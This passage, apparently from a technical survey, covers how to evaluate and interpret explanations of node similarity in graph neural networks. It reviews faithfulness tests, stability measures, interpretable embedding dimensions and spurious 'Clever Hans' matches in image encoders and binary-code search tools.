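The published results look more like what edges at full strength would produce. Weights as small as these would leave both graphs nearly without edges, so both fidelity values would tend to have the same sign, but for most combinations the signs are opposite. With integrated gradients, keeping the negative edges lowered the average score in all 116 combinations. The code that accompanies the paper would show which weights were used. The weights also matter for the sparsity result, because dropping edges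 with tiny weights would change little whatever the quality of the explanation. Anyone repeating the test should set the kept edges to 1 and the others to 0.

### Why cosine gradients pass one test and fail another

Borile and colleagues found that integrated gradients became much less accurate when the decoder used a cosine, while Daza and colleagues used only cosines and found that integrated gradients worked well. Both results can be right because the two studies' tests measure different things.

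Suppose that a, x, y and z in the small graph belong to one group, as in the stochastic block model. All three of a's edges are then important under the rule that generated the links. The gradient of the cosine is positive for the edge to x, zero for the edge to z and negative for the edge to y, so with a cutoff at zero the explanation includes only one of the three. With the dot product, the edges to x and z both get positive values, so the explanation includes two.

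The same values correctly predict the direction of the changes. Keeping the edges to x and z raises the cosine, and keeping the edge to y lowers it. The explanation fails the first test because y belongs to the right group, but passes the second because y turns a's embedding away from b's.

The models also differed in how they used the cosine. In the comparison by Borile and colleagues, it was part of the link predictor. Daza and colleagues explained autoencoders that had learned from dot products, and used the cosine only to compare the finished embeddings. They expect other similarity measures to behave like the cosine, but did not test any. Running both tests on one trained model, with a dot product and a cosine in turn, would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the training.

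## How faithfulness tests mislead, and how to guard against it

In a removal test, we attribute any change in a model's output to the missing parts, but the change can have other causes. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed this in *GInX-Eval* using deliberately wrong explanations. They trained a GNN to distinguish graphs containing small grids from graphs containing house shapes, then removed edges, starting with those outside the grids and houses. Removing these edges lowered the model's accuracy, even though they had no bearing on the class.

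### Graphs unlike the training data

A model learns what to output for graphs like those in its training data, but removing nodes can produce very different graphs. For molecules that cause mutations, for example, the accepted explanation is often a nitro group, NO₂, which has only two bonds. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a test that keeps only the explanation runs the model on this fragment, although the model was trained on whole molecules. Amara and colleagues found that their model's embeddings of such fragments lay closer to those of harmless molecules, so the model labelled the fragments harmless and the test counted a correct explanation as wrong.

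GInX-Eval addresses this by fine-tuning the model after removing edges. For each explanation method, it removes the 10% of edges the method ranks highest from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs and measures accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. In the grid-and-house task, removing irrelevant edges first no longer lowered accuracy, but removing the grids and houses first lowered it sharply once 10% of edges were gone.

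This requires ten rounds of fine-tuning per explanation method, plus explanations for the entire training set. On the mutation data, one round took 67 seconds with a GIN, so ten rounds take about 11 minutes, or almost an hour with the five random seeds that Amara and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. In GInX-Eval, integrated gradients and leave-one-out removal mostly did no better than random edge selection, although gradient methods do well in tests on fixed models. Leave-one-out removal records exactly how the original model responds to each missing edge, so its poor result suggests that GInX-Eval instead measures how accurately a model can predict without the removed edges after learning to use the rest. If edges carry overlapping information, accuracy can stay high. On the mutation data, it was still 85% after fine-tuning with a random half of the edges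 missing, compared with 91% on intact graphs.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe a remedy that needs less computation because all explanation methods share one fine-tuned copy of the model. They train this copy on inputs with up to 10% of their parts missing at random. The test then removes a random half of the explanation, but never more than 10% of the input, so the altered inputs resemble those the copy was trained on. Rong and colleagues had identified a leak in retraining tests, where the pattern of missing parts itself reveals the class. *F-Fidelity* avoids this leak because its training masks do not depend on any explanation.

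Zheng and colleagues compared faithfulness tests by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking of the explanations in advance. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the correct one for an image classifier, when the tests removed the pixels that the explanations marked as important. A value of 1 means the ranking was correct, and −1 means it was exactly reversed.

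| Test | SmoothGrad Squared explanations | Grad-CAM explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| Retraining for each explanation method | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Removing a random half, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With Grad-CAM, plain removal ranked the explanations in almost reverse order, and retraining ranked them even less accurately. When the tests kept the important pixels and removed the others, all four tests ranked the explanations correctly, which is a good reason to run both versions. Comparing two explanation methods on a larger image set took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with retraining. The experiments covered images, sensor data and text, but no graphs.

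Whether fine-tuning is necessary depends on the model. Blanking a random 10% of pixels cut the image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while hiding 10% of the words lowered a text classifier's accuracy by less than three points. Plain removal worked about as well as F-Fidelity on that text model. For similarity, the equivalent check is to delete random edges near the compared nodes and measure how much the scores change.

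Applying F-Fidelity to the similarity of two nodes requires two changes. Without labels, fine-tuning has to continue the model's own training task, such as predicting links, on graphs with missing edges. It also has to remove those edges in clusters. If a tenth of all edges are removed at random, a node with four edges loses all four only once in 10,000 times, but a removal test may remove them all. Retraining for each explanation is hardly an option, because Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes in a single graph, and removing the edges that explain one pair leaves the training data almost unchanged.

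The fine-tuned copy is also a different model, and Zheng and colleagues found that heavier masking during fine-tuning reduces its agreement with the original. Before using a copy, one should therefore compare its similarity scores with the original's on the intact graph.

The test in the third row of the table comes from the earlier paper on GNNs and needs no training at all. For a similarity score s and an explanation E, it becomes

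$$\Delta(E) = s(G) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(G \setminus R_n),$$

where each $R_n$ is a random part of E, for instance half of its edges. This keeps the graph closer to the original but can hide redundancy. In the earlier example where a's only neighbours are x and its exact copy, removing either one changes nothing, so Δ is 0 even though the two matter together.

Test results also depend on how edges are removed. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero, and the top three explanation methods differed between the two approaches on five of six data sets. In one of their architectures, a zero weight does not block the message, because the layer adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's vector instead of multiplying the vector by it. Anyone who zeroes weights should first check that the neighbour's features no longer affect the output.

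### Planted answers that the model does not use

In synthetic graphs, researchers usually treat the planted pattern as the correct explanation, but a model may need only part of it. For example, *GNNExplainer*'s benchmark plants houses made of a square with a triangle on top. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the square or the triangle alone also leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explanation that highlights just the triangle could therefore be faithful to the model and still score lower for the missing edges. *BAGEL* (2022) raises the same concern about explanations collected from other sources, since it is often unclear whether the model used them.

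*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest pattern that is enough for the particular model and treating it as the correct explanation. For similarity scores, one can run the model with only the planted edges, then without them, and grade explanations only on pairs where those edges account for most of the score. The hand-written digit-matching function described earlier avoids some, but not all, of this uncertainty.

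Planted answers are still useful. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared them with a removal-based measure on three data sets and found that both ranked explanation methods similarly. A disagreement between the two measures is therefore worth investigating, because it could come from the explanation, the altered graphs or the planted answer.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge explanations by whether they help a new model generalise. They train a GNN with a penalty on its gradients at nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant, then test it on a different kind of graph, such as heavier molecules than those in training. The score for an explainer E is the relative gain over an ordinary GNN:

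$$\mathrm{EGS}(E) = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided by } E} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%.$$

The reasoning is that the true cause of a property should predict it everywhere, while accidental correlations should fail in some settings. The study covers 11,200 combinations of data sets, splits, architectures and explainers, all for classification.

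Testing how well a model generalises when guided by an explanation can help a chemist find the part of a molecule responsible for a property, but it does not measure faithfulness. If the original model relies on an accidental correlation, a faithful explanation will highlight it, and the guided model will generalise badly. The method also needs labels, which most similarity models lack.

### Explanations that change between runs

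GNNExplainer starts from random weights, so two runs on the same pair can highlight different edges. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measure this by scaling two lists of edge attributions to length one, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, and computing

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat a - \hat b\rVert}{2}.$$

They also compare each explanation with random orders. Their "pertinence" is the share of points on a deletion curve where deleting in the explanation's order lowers the output more than deleting in a random order. Random explanations should score about 0.5, although counting ties as failures can lower this.

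Their edge regression tasks are the closest of these experiments to similarity scoring, because the model outputs a continuous number for a pair of nodes. The table shows averages over a modified film-rating data set and a synthetic one. GraphMask is the learned-baseline method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues.

| Method | Edge stability | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence | Seconds per explanation |
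|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| LRP | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.74 |
| GraphMask | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 7.44 |

Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients with a small fraction of the computation. LRP was perfectly stable but much less faithful, so stability alone is weak evidence of quality. These results are consistent with the link-prediction tests in the previous section, where integrated gradients also beat LRP and GNNExplainer.

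GNNExplainer's stability of 0.99 may overstate its consistency, because the formula gives high scores to masks whose weights are all similar. If two runs give every edge a weight of about 0.5, with independent random variation of 0.05, their rankings are unrelated but their stability is still 0.93. The overlap between the two runs' top ten edges, or a rank correlation, would reveal the disagreement.

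Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, use an overlap measure of this kind, dividing the number of nodes that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Consistency between runs was low for all the models they examined with built-in interpretability, especially on real data. To measure robustness, they slightly change the node features or edges and compare the explanations before and after, discarding cases where the predicted class changes.

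An explanation method can score low on robustness even when its explanations are correct. In a ReLU network, a small change to the input graph can switch a neuron on or off, which also changes the true contributions of the nodes. A deletion test on the altered graph can show whether the new explanation is right.

### Why self-explaining GNNs contradict themselves

Some GNNs produce explanations as part of their predictions. They first give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, then classify the weighted graph. When such a model runs again on its own weighted graph, it may select different edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to message passing. The model computes edge weights from node vectors, which depend on the weights of the surrounding edges. Lowering one edge's weight therefore changes the information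 the model uses to score neighbouring edges.

That explains why weights can change, but important edges mostly kept theirs on benchmarks with planted answers. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stable signal that marks some edges as important or unimportant, while the weights of other edges depend on their surroundings. They measured the correlation between changes in an edge's weight and changes in the weights of neighbouring edges. With a weak penalty on the size of explanations, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges. With a very strong penalty, it was at least as high for important edges, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is a correlation in one type of model on one synthetic data set.

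Their remedy reduces the weight of edges that change between the two passes:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\,(1-\eta\,\lvert m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\rvert)\,m^{(1)}\big),$$

where $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the edge's weights in the first and second pass and η sets the strength of the correction. It adds 4–6% to the computing time, and Tai and colleagues report consistently better explanations.

Explaining a cosine a second time, using only the edges kept from the first explanation, can give different results even with an ordinary GNN. In the small graph, with the divisor fixed at 3, the gradients for the edges to x, y and z are 0.118, −0.118 and 0. When we keep only the edges to x and z, their gradients become 0.085 and −0.021. Node z now lowers the cosine because removing y turns the embedding of a towards b, and z turns it back. Both explanations are correct for their own graph. For a similarity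 score, a change on the second pass therefore shows that an edge's effect depends on other edges, and not every such edge is noise.

### Attributions that survive random weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if we replace the model's weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that some explanation methods for image models act much like edge detectors, which trace outlines in a picture. Such explanations can look convincing but reveal little about the model.

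GNNs have a similar problem, because the graph itself determines much of the result. For a linear encoder that averages neighbours' features and multiplies them by a weight matrix W, the contribution of a pair of nodes p and q to the dot product is

$$\alpha_{ip}\,\beta_{jq}\; x_p^\top W W^\top x_q.$$

If W has d columns and independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d, then $WW^\top$ is the identity matrix on average, so the expected attributions are the same as those of the model without weights. In the small graph with 64-dimensional embeddings, x would get 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and y would get 0 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Attributions from a random network would therefore usually still identify x as the neighbour that makes a similar to b.

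This makes the check harder to interpret. If the attributions stay the same but the similarity scores change, the explanation method is probably ignoring the weights. If both stay the same, the method may be faithful to a model whose training added little, which is plausible given how well the untrained GCNs in the first section did on Cora. The check is therefore most informative for pairs whose similarity changed a lot during training.

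Comparing a trained model's attributions with those of a random model also requires a reference point, because two models trained from different random seeds also produce different attributions. If the trained model's attributions correlate 0.8 with those of a second trained model and 0.3 with those of a random one, the explanation reflects what the model learned. If both correlations are 0.8, the explanation mostly reflects the graph and its features.

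### Embeddings that point in nearly the same direction

Every round of message passing makes linked nodes more alike. In the small graph, x and y begin with features at right angles and have only a as a neighbour. Their cosine similarity then rises quickly:

| Rounds of message passing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of x and y | 0 | 0.600 | 0.882 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

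The same happens in a GCN without trained weights or nonlinearities. On a connected graph, repeated multiplication by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ moves all embeddings towards the same direction, and each embedding's length becomes proportional to the square root of its node's number of links. In the limit, all cosines equal 1 and dot products vary only with the link counts. Training can slow or prevent this. Two-layer models are usually far from the limit, as the low average scores on Squirrel in the previous section suggest.

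When the cosine is near its limit of 1, real effects look like rounding errors. With five rounds, setting z's features to zero lowers the cosine of x and y from 0.9980 to 0.9973. This change is less than two steps in the half-precision format that some systems use to save memory, which has steps of about 0.0005 in this range. The bfloat16 format has steps of about 0.004 and cannot represent the change. But the angle between the embeddings grows from 3.58° to 4.24°, an increase of 18%.

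A histogram of cosines for random pairs is enough to detect the problem. If most of the cosines lie between 0.99 and 1, a change of 0.001 can move a node a long way up or down a ranking. Computing embeddings in full precision then helps, as does reporting each change as an angle, a change in rank, or a multiple of the standard deviation of the random pairs' scores.

Another option is to subtract the average embedding before computing the cosine. Subtracting the average over a, x, y and z restores the contrast between x and y, whose cosine becomes −1 after one or more rounds. But it turns the embeddings of a and z into zero vectors, so their cosines are undefined. Subtracting the average also changes the score, so it is a poor way to explain a search tool that ranks by the ordinary cosine.

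### Large and redundant explanations

*BAGEL* notes that the whole graph is a perfectly faithful explanation if the test is whether an explanation reproduces the score, because the whole graph always does. Removing the whole graph also tends to change the score a lot. Tests that ignore size therefore favour long explanations, and padding can go unpenalised. In the small model, adding a hundred edges from outside the receptive fields would not change the result of either test.

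When edges are redundant, the two tests can give different results for the same explanation. If a's only neighbours are x and a copy of x, an explanation that lists only x passes the test that keeps only the edge to x, but fails the test that removes that edge. An explanation that lists both neighbours passes both tests, although either one is enough to produce the score.

Comparing explanations of the same size solves only part of the problem, because some methods give most edges a score of exactly zero. Once the edges with non-zero scores run out, the test takes the rest in arbitrary order. Amara and colleagues therefore compare methods only at sizes for which every method has enough edges with non-zero scores. In their data sets, the accepted explanations contained between 4% and 24% of the edges.

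*F-Fidelity* offers a way to estimate how large an explanation should be. If the explanation ranks the parts correctly and their importance falls into clear levels, the effect of removal grows until the explanation includes all the most important parts, then eventually falls as less important parts dilute the explanation. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this with pictures in which a digit filled 10% to 25% of the area. For a similarity score that depends weakly on many shared neighbours, the effect may have no such turning point.

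Random baselines can also be too easy to beat. In a two-layer GNN, all information from other nodes must cross an edge that touches one of the compared nodes, so these edges usually matter more than those a step further away. A method that only picks the nearest edges could therefore beat random choices from the whole receptive field. A stricter baseline randomly picks the same number of edges at each distance as the explanation.

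### From classes to a continuous score

Apart from the regression tasks of Nerini and colleagues, the graph experiments in this section all concern classification. Their measures need the following changes for similarity:

| In classification tests | For a similarity score |
|---|---|
| Whether the prediction stays correct | Signed and absolute change in the score, relative to the spread of scores for random pairs |
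| Small changes to the graph that leave the class the same | Small changes that keep the score within a chosen tolerance |
| Fewest removals that change the class | Fewest removals that take the partner out of the top ten results |
| Removal from one graph | Removal from each side separately, then from both |

Both the signed and absolute changes are necessary because increases for some pairs can cancel decreases for others. The last row matters most for models that compare separate graphs, since an explanation may be accurate for one graph and poor for the other.

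### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these precautions for edge explanations of node similarity. Nerini and colleagues recommend testing 50 to 100 cases for a first assessment and at least 200 before relying on a method in practice.

1. Choose the pairs. Take half from the top of real search results and half at random, and plot the scores of the random pairs to see whether they bunch near 1.
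2. Measure the model's sensitivity. Delete random edges near each pair and record how far the score moves. If it moves about as far as the effects under study, repeat the tests on a fine-tuned copy.
3. Remove and insert. For explanations of 5, 10 and 20 edges, remove them from the intact graph, then keep them and remove the rest. Test edges with positive and negative attributions separately.
4. Use two kinds of removal. Delete the edges, then restore them and replace their messages with an average message. For node explanations, compare deleting the nodes with blanking their features. If the conclusions differ, report both.
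5. Compare with random edges. Draw at least 30 random sets for each pair, with the same number of edges at each distance as the explanation. Record how often the explanation has the larger effect in the predicted direction, counting ties as half.
6. Repeat the explanation. Run methods that involve randomness at least five times and report how many of the top ten edges the runs share. For all methods, also make small changes to the graph that barely affect the score.
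7. Randomise the weights. Compare the attributions with those from an untrained network and from a second trained one, using pairs whose scores changed substantially during training.
8. Report individual pairs as well as averages. Give the share of pairs where the score moved in the predicted direction, the spread of the changes and the worst failures, with separate figures for the top search results.

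## What explanations show about the embedding model

In tests by Daza and colleagues on the knowledge graph DBpedia50k, a graph autoencoder gives *Lilium* and *Dendrobium*, two genera of flowering plants, a cosine similarity of 0.705. According to integrated gradients, the edges that raise this score most lead to *Plant* and *Flowering Plant*, the kingdom and division of both genera, and some other edges lower it. GNNExplainer highlights only a few edges, none of which touches either genus.

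GNNExplainer's answer has a serious problem. If we kept only the highlighted edges, both genera would lose all their neighbours, and the highlighted edges could not affect the score. The answer from integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, but it is easy to accept without a test because it matches what a botanist would say. We could test it by deleting the edges to *Plant* and *Flowering Plant* and recomputing the score.

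Even if the explanation passes, the two links can explain only why *Lilium* is closer to *Dendrobium* than to a city, not why it is closer to *Dendrobium* than to a rose. Other genera of flowering plants presumably have the same links. One pair also can't show whether the model relies on such categories in general.

### From one pair to the model

A claim about the model needs many pairs and a prediction that could turn out wrong. This takes four steps:

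1. Split the nodes into two halves and draw a sample of pairs from the first half.
2. Explain each pair, then add up the attributions by type of node, by distance from the compared node or by feature.
3. Turn the pattern into a prediction about how a specific change to the graph will alter the scores.
4. Make that change for pairs from the second half, and compare it with a random change of the same size.

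Splitting the nodes is better than splitting the pairs because one node can appear in many pairs. If two hundred pairs all include the same well-connected paper, they show more about that paper than about the model.

For step 2, suppose the attributions $a_p(i,j)$ add up to the score $s(i,j)$. The share of the scores that comes from a group of nodes g is then

$$\mathrm{share}(g) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)}\sum_{p \in g} a_p(i,j)}{\sum_{(i,j)} s(i,j)}.$$

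In the five-node graph, a's own features supply half of its dot product with b, and the nodes one step away supply the other half. Adding up the scores before dividing keeps pairs with scores near zero from dominating the result. Cosine gradients add up to zero, so the formula does not suit them, and it is better to report their positive and negative totals separately. Nodes two steps away usually outnumber direct neighbours, so they can have a larger total even if each one matters less.

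Averages can hide how much a node's contribution depends on the partner. In the earlier example, x contributes 1/3 to the score of a with b and nothing to the score of a with c, y does the reverse, and z contributes 1/6 to both. All three nodes average 1/6 over the two pairs. Reporting the spread along with the average would distinguish z from x and y.

High scores on DBpedia50k may depend mainly on shared category nodes such as *Plant*. If so, deleting links to shared categories should lower the cosine more than deleting the same number of links to other shared neighbours. For a fair comparison, the categories and the other neighbours need similar numbers of links, because a GCN gives less weight to well-connected neighbours.

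### Two encoders with similar accuracy

Explanations can reveal differences between models that accuracy does not. Borile and colleagues trained a variational graph autoencoder and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) to predict links on Cora. The autoencoder was slightly better at ranking true links above false ones (area under the ROC curve of 0.952 against 0.904), while the GIN classified slightly more pairs correctly (78% against 74%).

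The edge attributions for the GIN and the autoencoder were very different. For the GIN, adding or removing edges in the order given by integrated gradients consistently changed the predictions faster than doing so in random order. For the autoencoder, the order made almost no difference. The other explanation methods gave similar results. Borile and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder takes most of its signal from the node features alone, while the GIN also uses the citations. If so, new citations to a paper would barely change the results of a search tool built on the autoencoder.

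An area score near zero may also occur because the attributions rank the edges badly, even though the edges matter. The random-order curve can help separate these cases. If the output hardly changes between no edges and all edges, the model makes little use of them for that prediction, whereas if it changes a lot, the low score comes from poor ranking.

The results of Daza and colleagues are a reason to check this. They also trained a variational graph autoencoder on Cora, and keeping only the edges with positive integrated gradients raised its cosine scores by 0.392 on average, while keeping only those with negative values lowered them by 0.075. Edges clearly affected the similarities in that model. The two studies trained their models separately and explained different scores, so both findings could be right. The sigmoid in the link predictor could also hide the effect of edges on pairs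 with a large dot product.

To test directly how much each trained encoder relies on edges and features overall, one can run it without edges, then with the edges restored but the features shuffled among the nodes, and measure how much accuracy falls each time. This test doesn't need attributions, but they can then show which edges and features matter for particular pairs.

### Predicting similarity from features

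TACENR, the method of Papanikou and Pitoura, looks for patterns across many nodes without tracing the model's computation. To explain the embedding of a node v, it works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between v and every other node, giving more weight to embedding dimensions that vary more across the graph.
2. Select the nodes most similar to v and those least similar to it. In the experiments, these made up 10% of the graph. For embeddings trained without labels, the best mix was 20% similar and 80% dissimilar nodes.
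3. Describe each selected node by its attributes, its position and its structural role. The structural features include its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links, the number of triangles it belongs to and how densely its neighbours link to each other.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the ordinary, unweighted cosine from these features. The weights of the regression are the explanation.

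Papanikou and Pitoura repeated this for a random 10% of nodes in each graph and averaged the feature importances. They compared node2vec with three GNN encoders: a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Node2vec is an older method that gives similar embeddings to nodes that often appear close together on random walks. The table shows the main features for the GNNs and the regression's average error for the GCN. PPI is a network of interacting proteins.

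| Graph | Most influential features | Average error in the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | number of links, spread of PageRank scores, several words | 0.187 |
| CiteSeer | neighbours' average number of links, triangles, clustering | 0.150 |
| PubMed | neighbours' average number of links, clustering around neighbours, several words | 0.200 |
| PPI | protein attributes, triangles | 0.409 |

The explanations for the three GNNs were very similar on each graph, and Papanikou and Pitoura conclude that the data set shaped the embeddings more than the architecture did. On the benchmark of planted houses described earlier, local features such as triangles mattered most for nodes in the houses, while the spread of PageRank scores, which reflects a node's wider position in the graph, mattered most for the other nodes.

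For node2vec, the paper's introduction emphasises proximity, but structural features stand out in its results on real graphs. The choice of features could explain this difference. The standard list measures position only by the standard deviation of a node's personalised PageRank scores, which record how often random walks from that node visit the others. This describes a single node and doesn't measure how close two nodes are. When Papanikou and Pitoura added the shortest-path distance between the two nodes on Cora, it became one of the most influential features for every model, and the regression's error fell slightly. A feature can therefore look unimportant or be missing from the ranking because of what else is on the list.

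The weights are also hard to interpret when there are few nodes and many features. A tenth of the Cora graph is about 250 nodes, but each paper has 1,433 word features, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the selected nodes equally well. Regularised regressions, which favour small or few weights, had similar errors on Cora for the GNNs, and a useful next step would be to check whether they also pick the same features. The fit is much worse on PPI, where the average error for the GAT was 0.670 on a scale from −1 to 1, so readers can learn little about the embeddings from an explanation based on that regression.

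TACENR's main limitation is that it finds features that correlate with similarity, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model embeds each Cora paper from its words alone, without using the edges. Linked papers tend to share vocabulary, so distance in the graph would still help to predict similarity, and TACENR could rank it highly. TACENR therefore can't show whether the autoencoder of Borile and colleagues uses citations, but researchers can find this out by deleting the edges.

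Papanikou and Pitoura tested some explanations by removing highly ranked attributes from the input of classifiers, and found that the predicted probability usually fell faster than with random removal. That test covered only attributes, and only models trained with labels, so it does not support the structural findings in the table. TACENR is most useful for suggesting hypotheses, for instance that a model gives similar embeddings to papers whose neighbours have many links. One can test this by adding links to the neighbours of one paper and checking whether its similarities shift in the predicted direction.

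### Giving each dimension a meaning

Another way to describe a whole model is to give every embedding dimension a meaning. If dimension 17 stood for a particular research community, the product of two papers' coordinates on that dimension would show how much their ties to the community add to the dot product. The same list of communities would then explain every pair's score.

The dimensions of ordinary embeddings rarely have such a clear meaning. Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, convert existing embeddings into new ones whose dimensions correspond to parts of the graph. To find the part that belongs to dimension d, they measure how much the average product over all K dimensions falls when they leave out d. For an edge between nodes u and v, this simplifies to

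$$\mu_d(u,v) = \frac{1}{K-1}\Big(z_{ud}z_{vd} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{q} z_{uq}z_{vq}\Big).$$

Each dimension gets the edges for which its product is above the average across all dimensions. DINE then trains a small autoencoder, which compresses the old embedding into a new one and reconstructs the old one from it. Two penalties push the dimensions to cover different parts of the graph and keep any dimension from being empty.

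*Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) instead trains interpretable embeddings from the start, using a method called DISENE. Training rewards the model for giving similar embeddings to nodes that appear together on random walks, and for matching separate dimensions to separate subgraphs. To assign edges to dimensions, DISENE compares an edge with the average edge on the same dimension, whereas DINE compares a dimension with the other dimensions on the same edge.

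The DISENE experiments measured how well each dimension's edges match a single community (a densely linked group of nodes). A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Embedding | Cora | PPI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk (random walks) | 0.363 | 0.281 |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.299 | 0.263 |
| DeepWalk converted by DINE | 0.511 | 0.569 |
| Graph autoencoder converted by DINE | 0.569 | 0.484 |
| DISENE with a graph convolution | 0.834 | 0.515 |

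Both methods make dimensions much easier to interpret. DISENE has by far the best score on Cora, and the DINE version of DeepWalk has the best score on PPI. The only node feature the GNNs received in these experiments was each node's identity, so the dimensions describe only the graph's structure. The experiments therefore don't test whether a dimension could stand for a topic in the papers' words.

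DINE's explanations apply to the new embeddings it produces, not to the ones a search tool already uses. The conversion is nonlinear, so it can change which nodes are most similar. Using DINE to explain an existing tool therefore requires checking that both sets of embeddings return mostly the same results. DINE also restricts every coordinate to values between 0 and 1, so no dimension can lower a dot product, and the explanations can show what two nodes have in common but not what makes them less similar.

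A dimension's subgraph may also include nodes outside the receptive fields of the two compared nodes. A node's coordinate can show how strongly the node belongs to a community without showing which neighbours or features led the encoder to compute that value. One can identify these by applying integrated gradients to the coordinate, which combines a description of the whole model with an explanation of the individual pair.

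### When two items match for the wrong reason

Explanations are especially useful when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The paper uses BiLRP, the pairwise method described earlier, to explain why image encoders trained without labels represent two pictures as similar.

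One encoder was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. It produced similar embeddings for chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. BiLRP traced the similarity in two example pairs to text printed on the images. All the COVID-19 images came from one collection, which also contained some images of patients without the disease. A classifier built on the embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy overall but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 COVID-negative test images from that collection (40%). The exact rate is uncertain with so few images, but the classifier made no mistakes on the images from the other collection.

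The researchers found a similar problem in CLIP, which matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. They tested this by adding a logo to every photograph in a task with eight types of truck. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text and repeated the test.

| Model | Accuracy on the original photographs | Accuracy with a logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
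| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text-sensitive parts | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Model trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, and the repair removed nearly all of that loss. The logo had almost no effect on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same image. This agrees with their explanations, which highlighted the truck itself. The repair changed the encoder, so other classifiers that use the same embeddings could benefit too.

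The encoders may also have matched photographs of fish by the people holding them, but the evidence for this second problem is weaker. On photographs that include people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. But it also fell by two points for the model trained with labels, so these photographs may simply be harder to classify.

The researchers expect their approach to extend to other kinds of data, including graphs, but tested it only on images. A small example shows what a similar fault could look like in a graph. Nodes b and c have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no links, so their cosine is 0. Now link both to a new node h with features (1, 1). Their embeddings become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine jumps to 0.8. The dot product is 4, which divides among pairs of nodes as follows:

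| | c | h |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 2 |

Every contribution involves h, and half of the score comes from h matching itself. This may be a good reason to call b and c similar if h is a rare research topic, but it is almost no reason if h is a page that nearly every other page links to. The attributions are the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know the subject to decide whether a match is spurious.

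Adding a suspected artefact to a graph is harder than adding a logo to a photograph, because a new node changes its neighbours' link counts or averages, which can alter the score whatever the node represents. A fair test therefore compares the result with that from a second copy of the graph, in which a neutral node has been added with the same links. If the artefact does cause false matches, the simplest repair is to delete such nodes before encoding, though the model may need retraining if it performs poorly without them.

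### Matching the wrong functions in computer programs

Search tools for compiled software have a related problem. They often represent a function as a graph whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are the possible jumps between blocks. A GNN can then embed each function, and the tool looks for functions with similar embeddings, for instance to find known security flaws in a router's software. Fu, Lu and colleagues (*Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection*, 2024) compared 15 such systems, including several that use GNNs, and counted two functions as a correct match if both came from the same source code.

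High similarity scores did not reliably indicate real matches. When Gemini-skip, a GNN-based system, searched for one flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, it found seven real matches with scores between 0.80 and 0.93. In a search for another flaw, the top ten results all scored above 0.9, but none was a real match. No single cutoff works for both searches. Fu and colleagues call this problem "embedding collision", meaning that different functions get similar embeddings, and consider it an intrinsic limitation of GNN-based systems.

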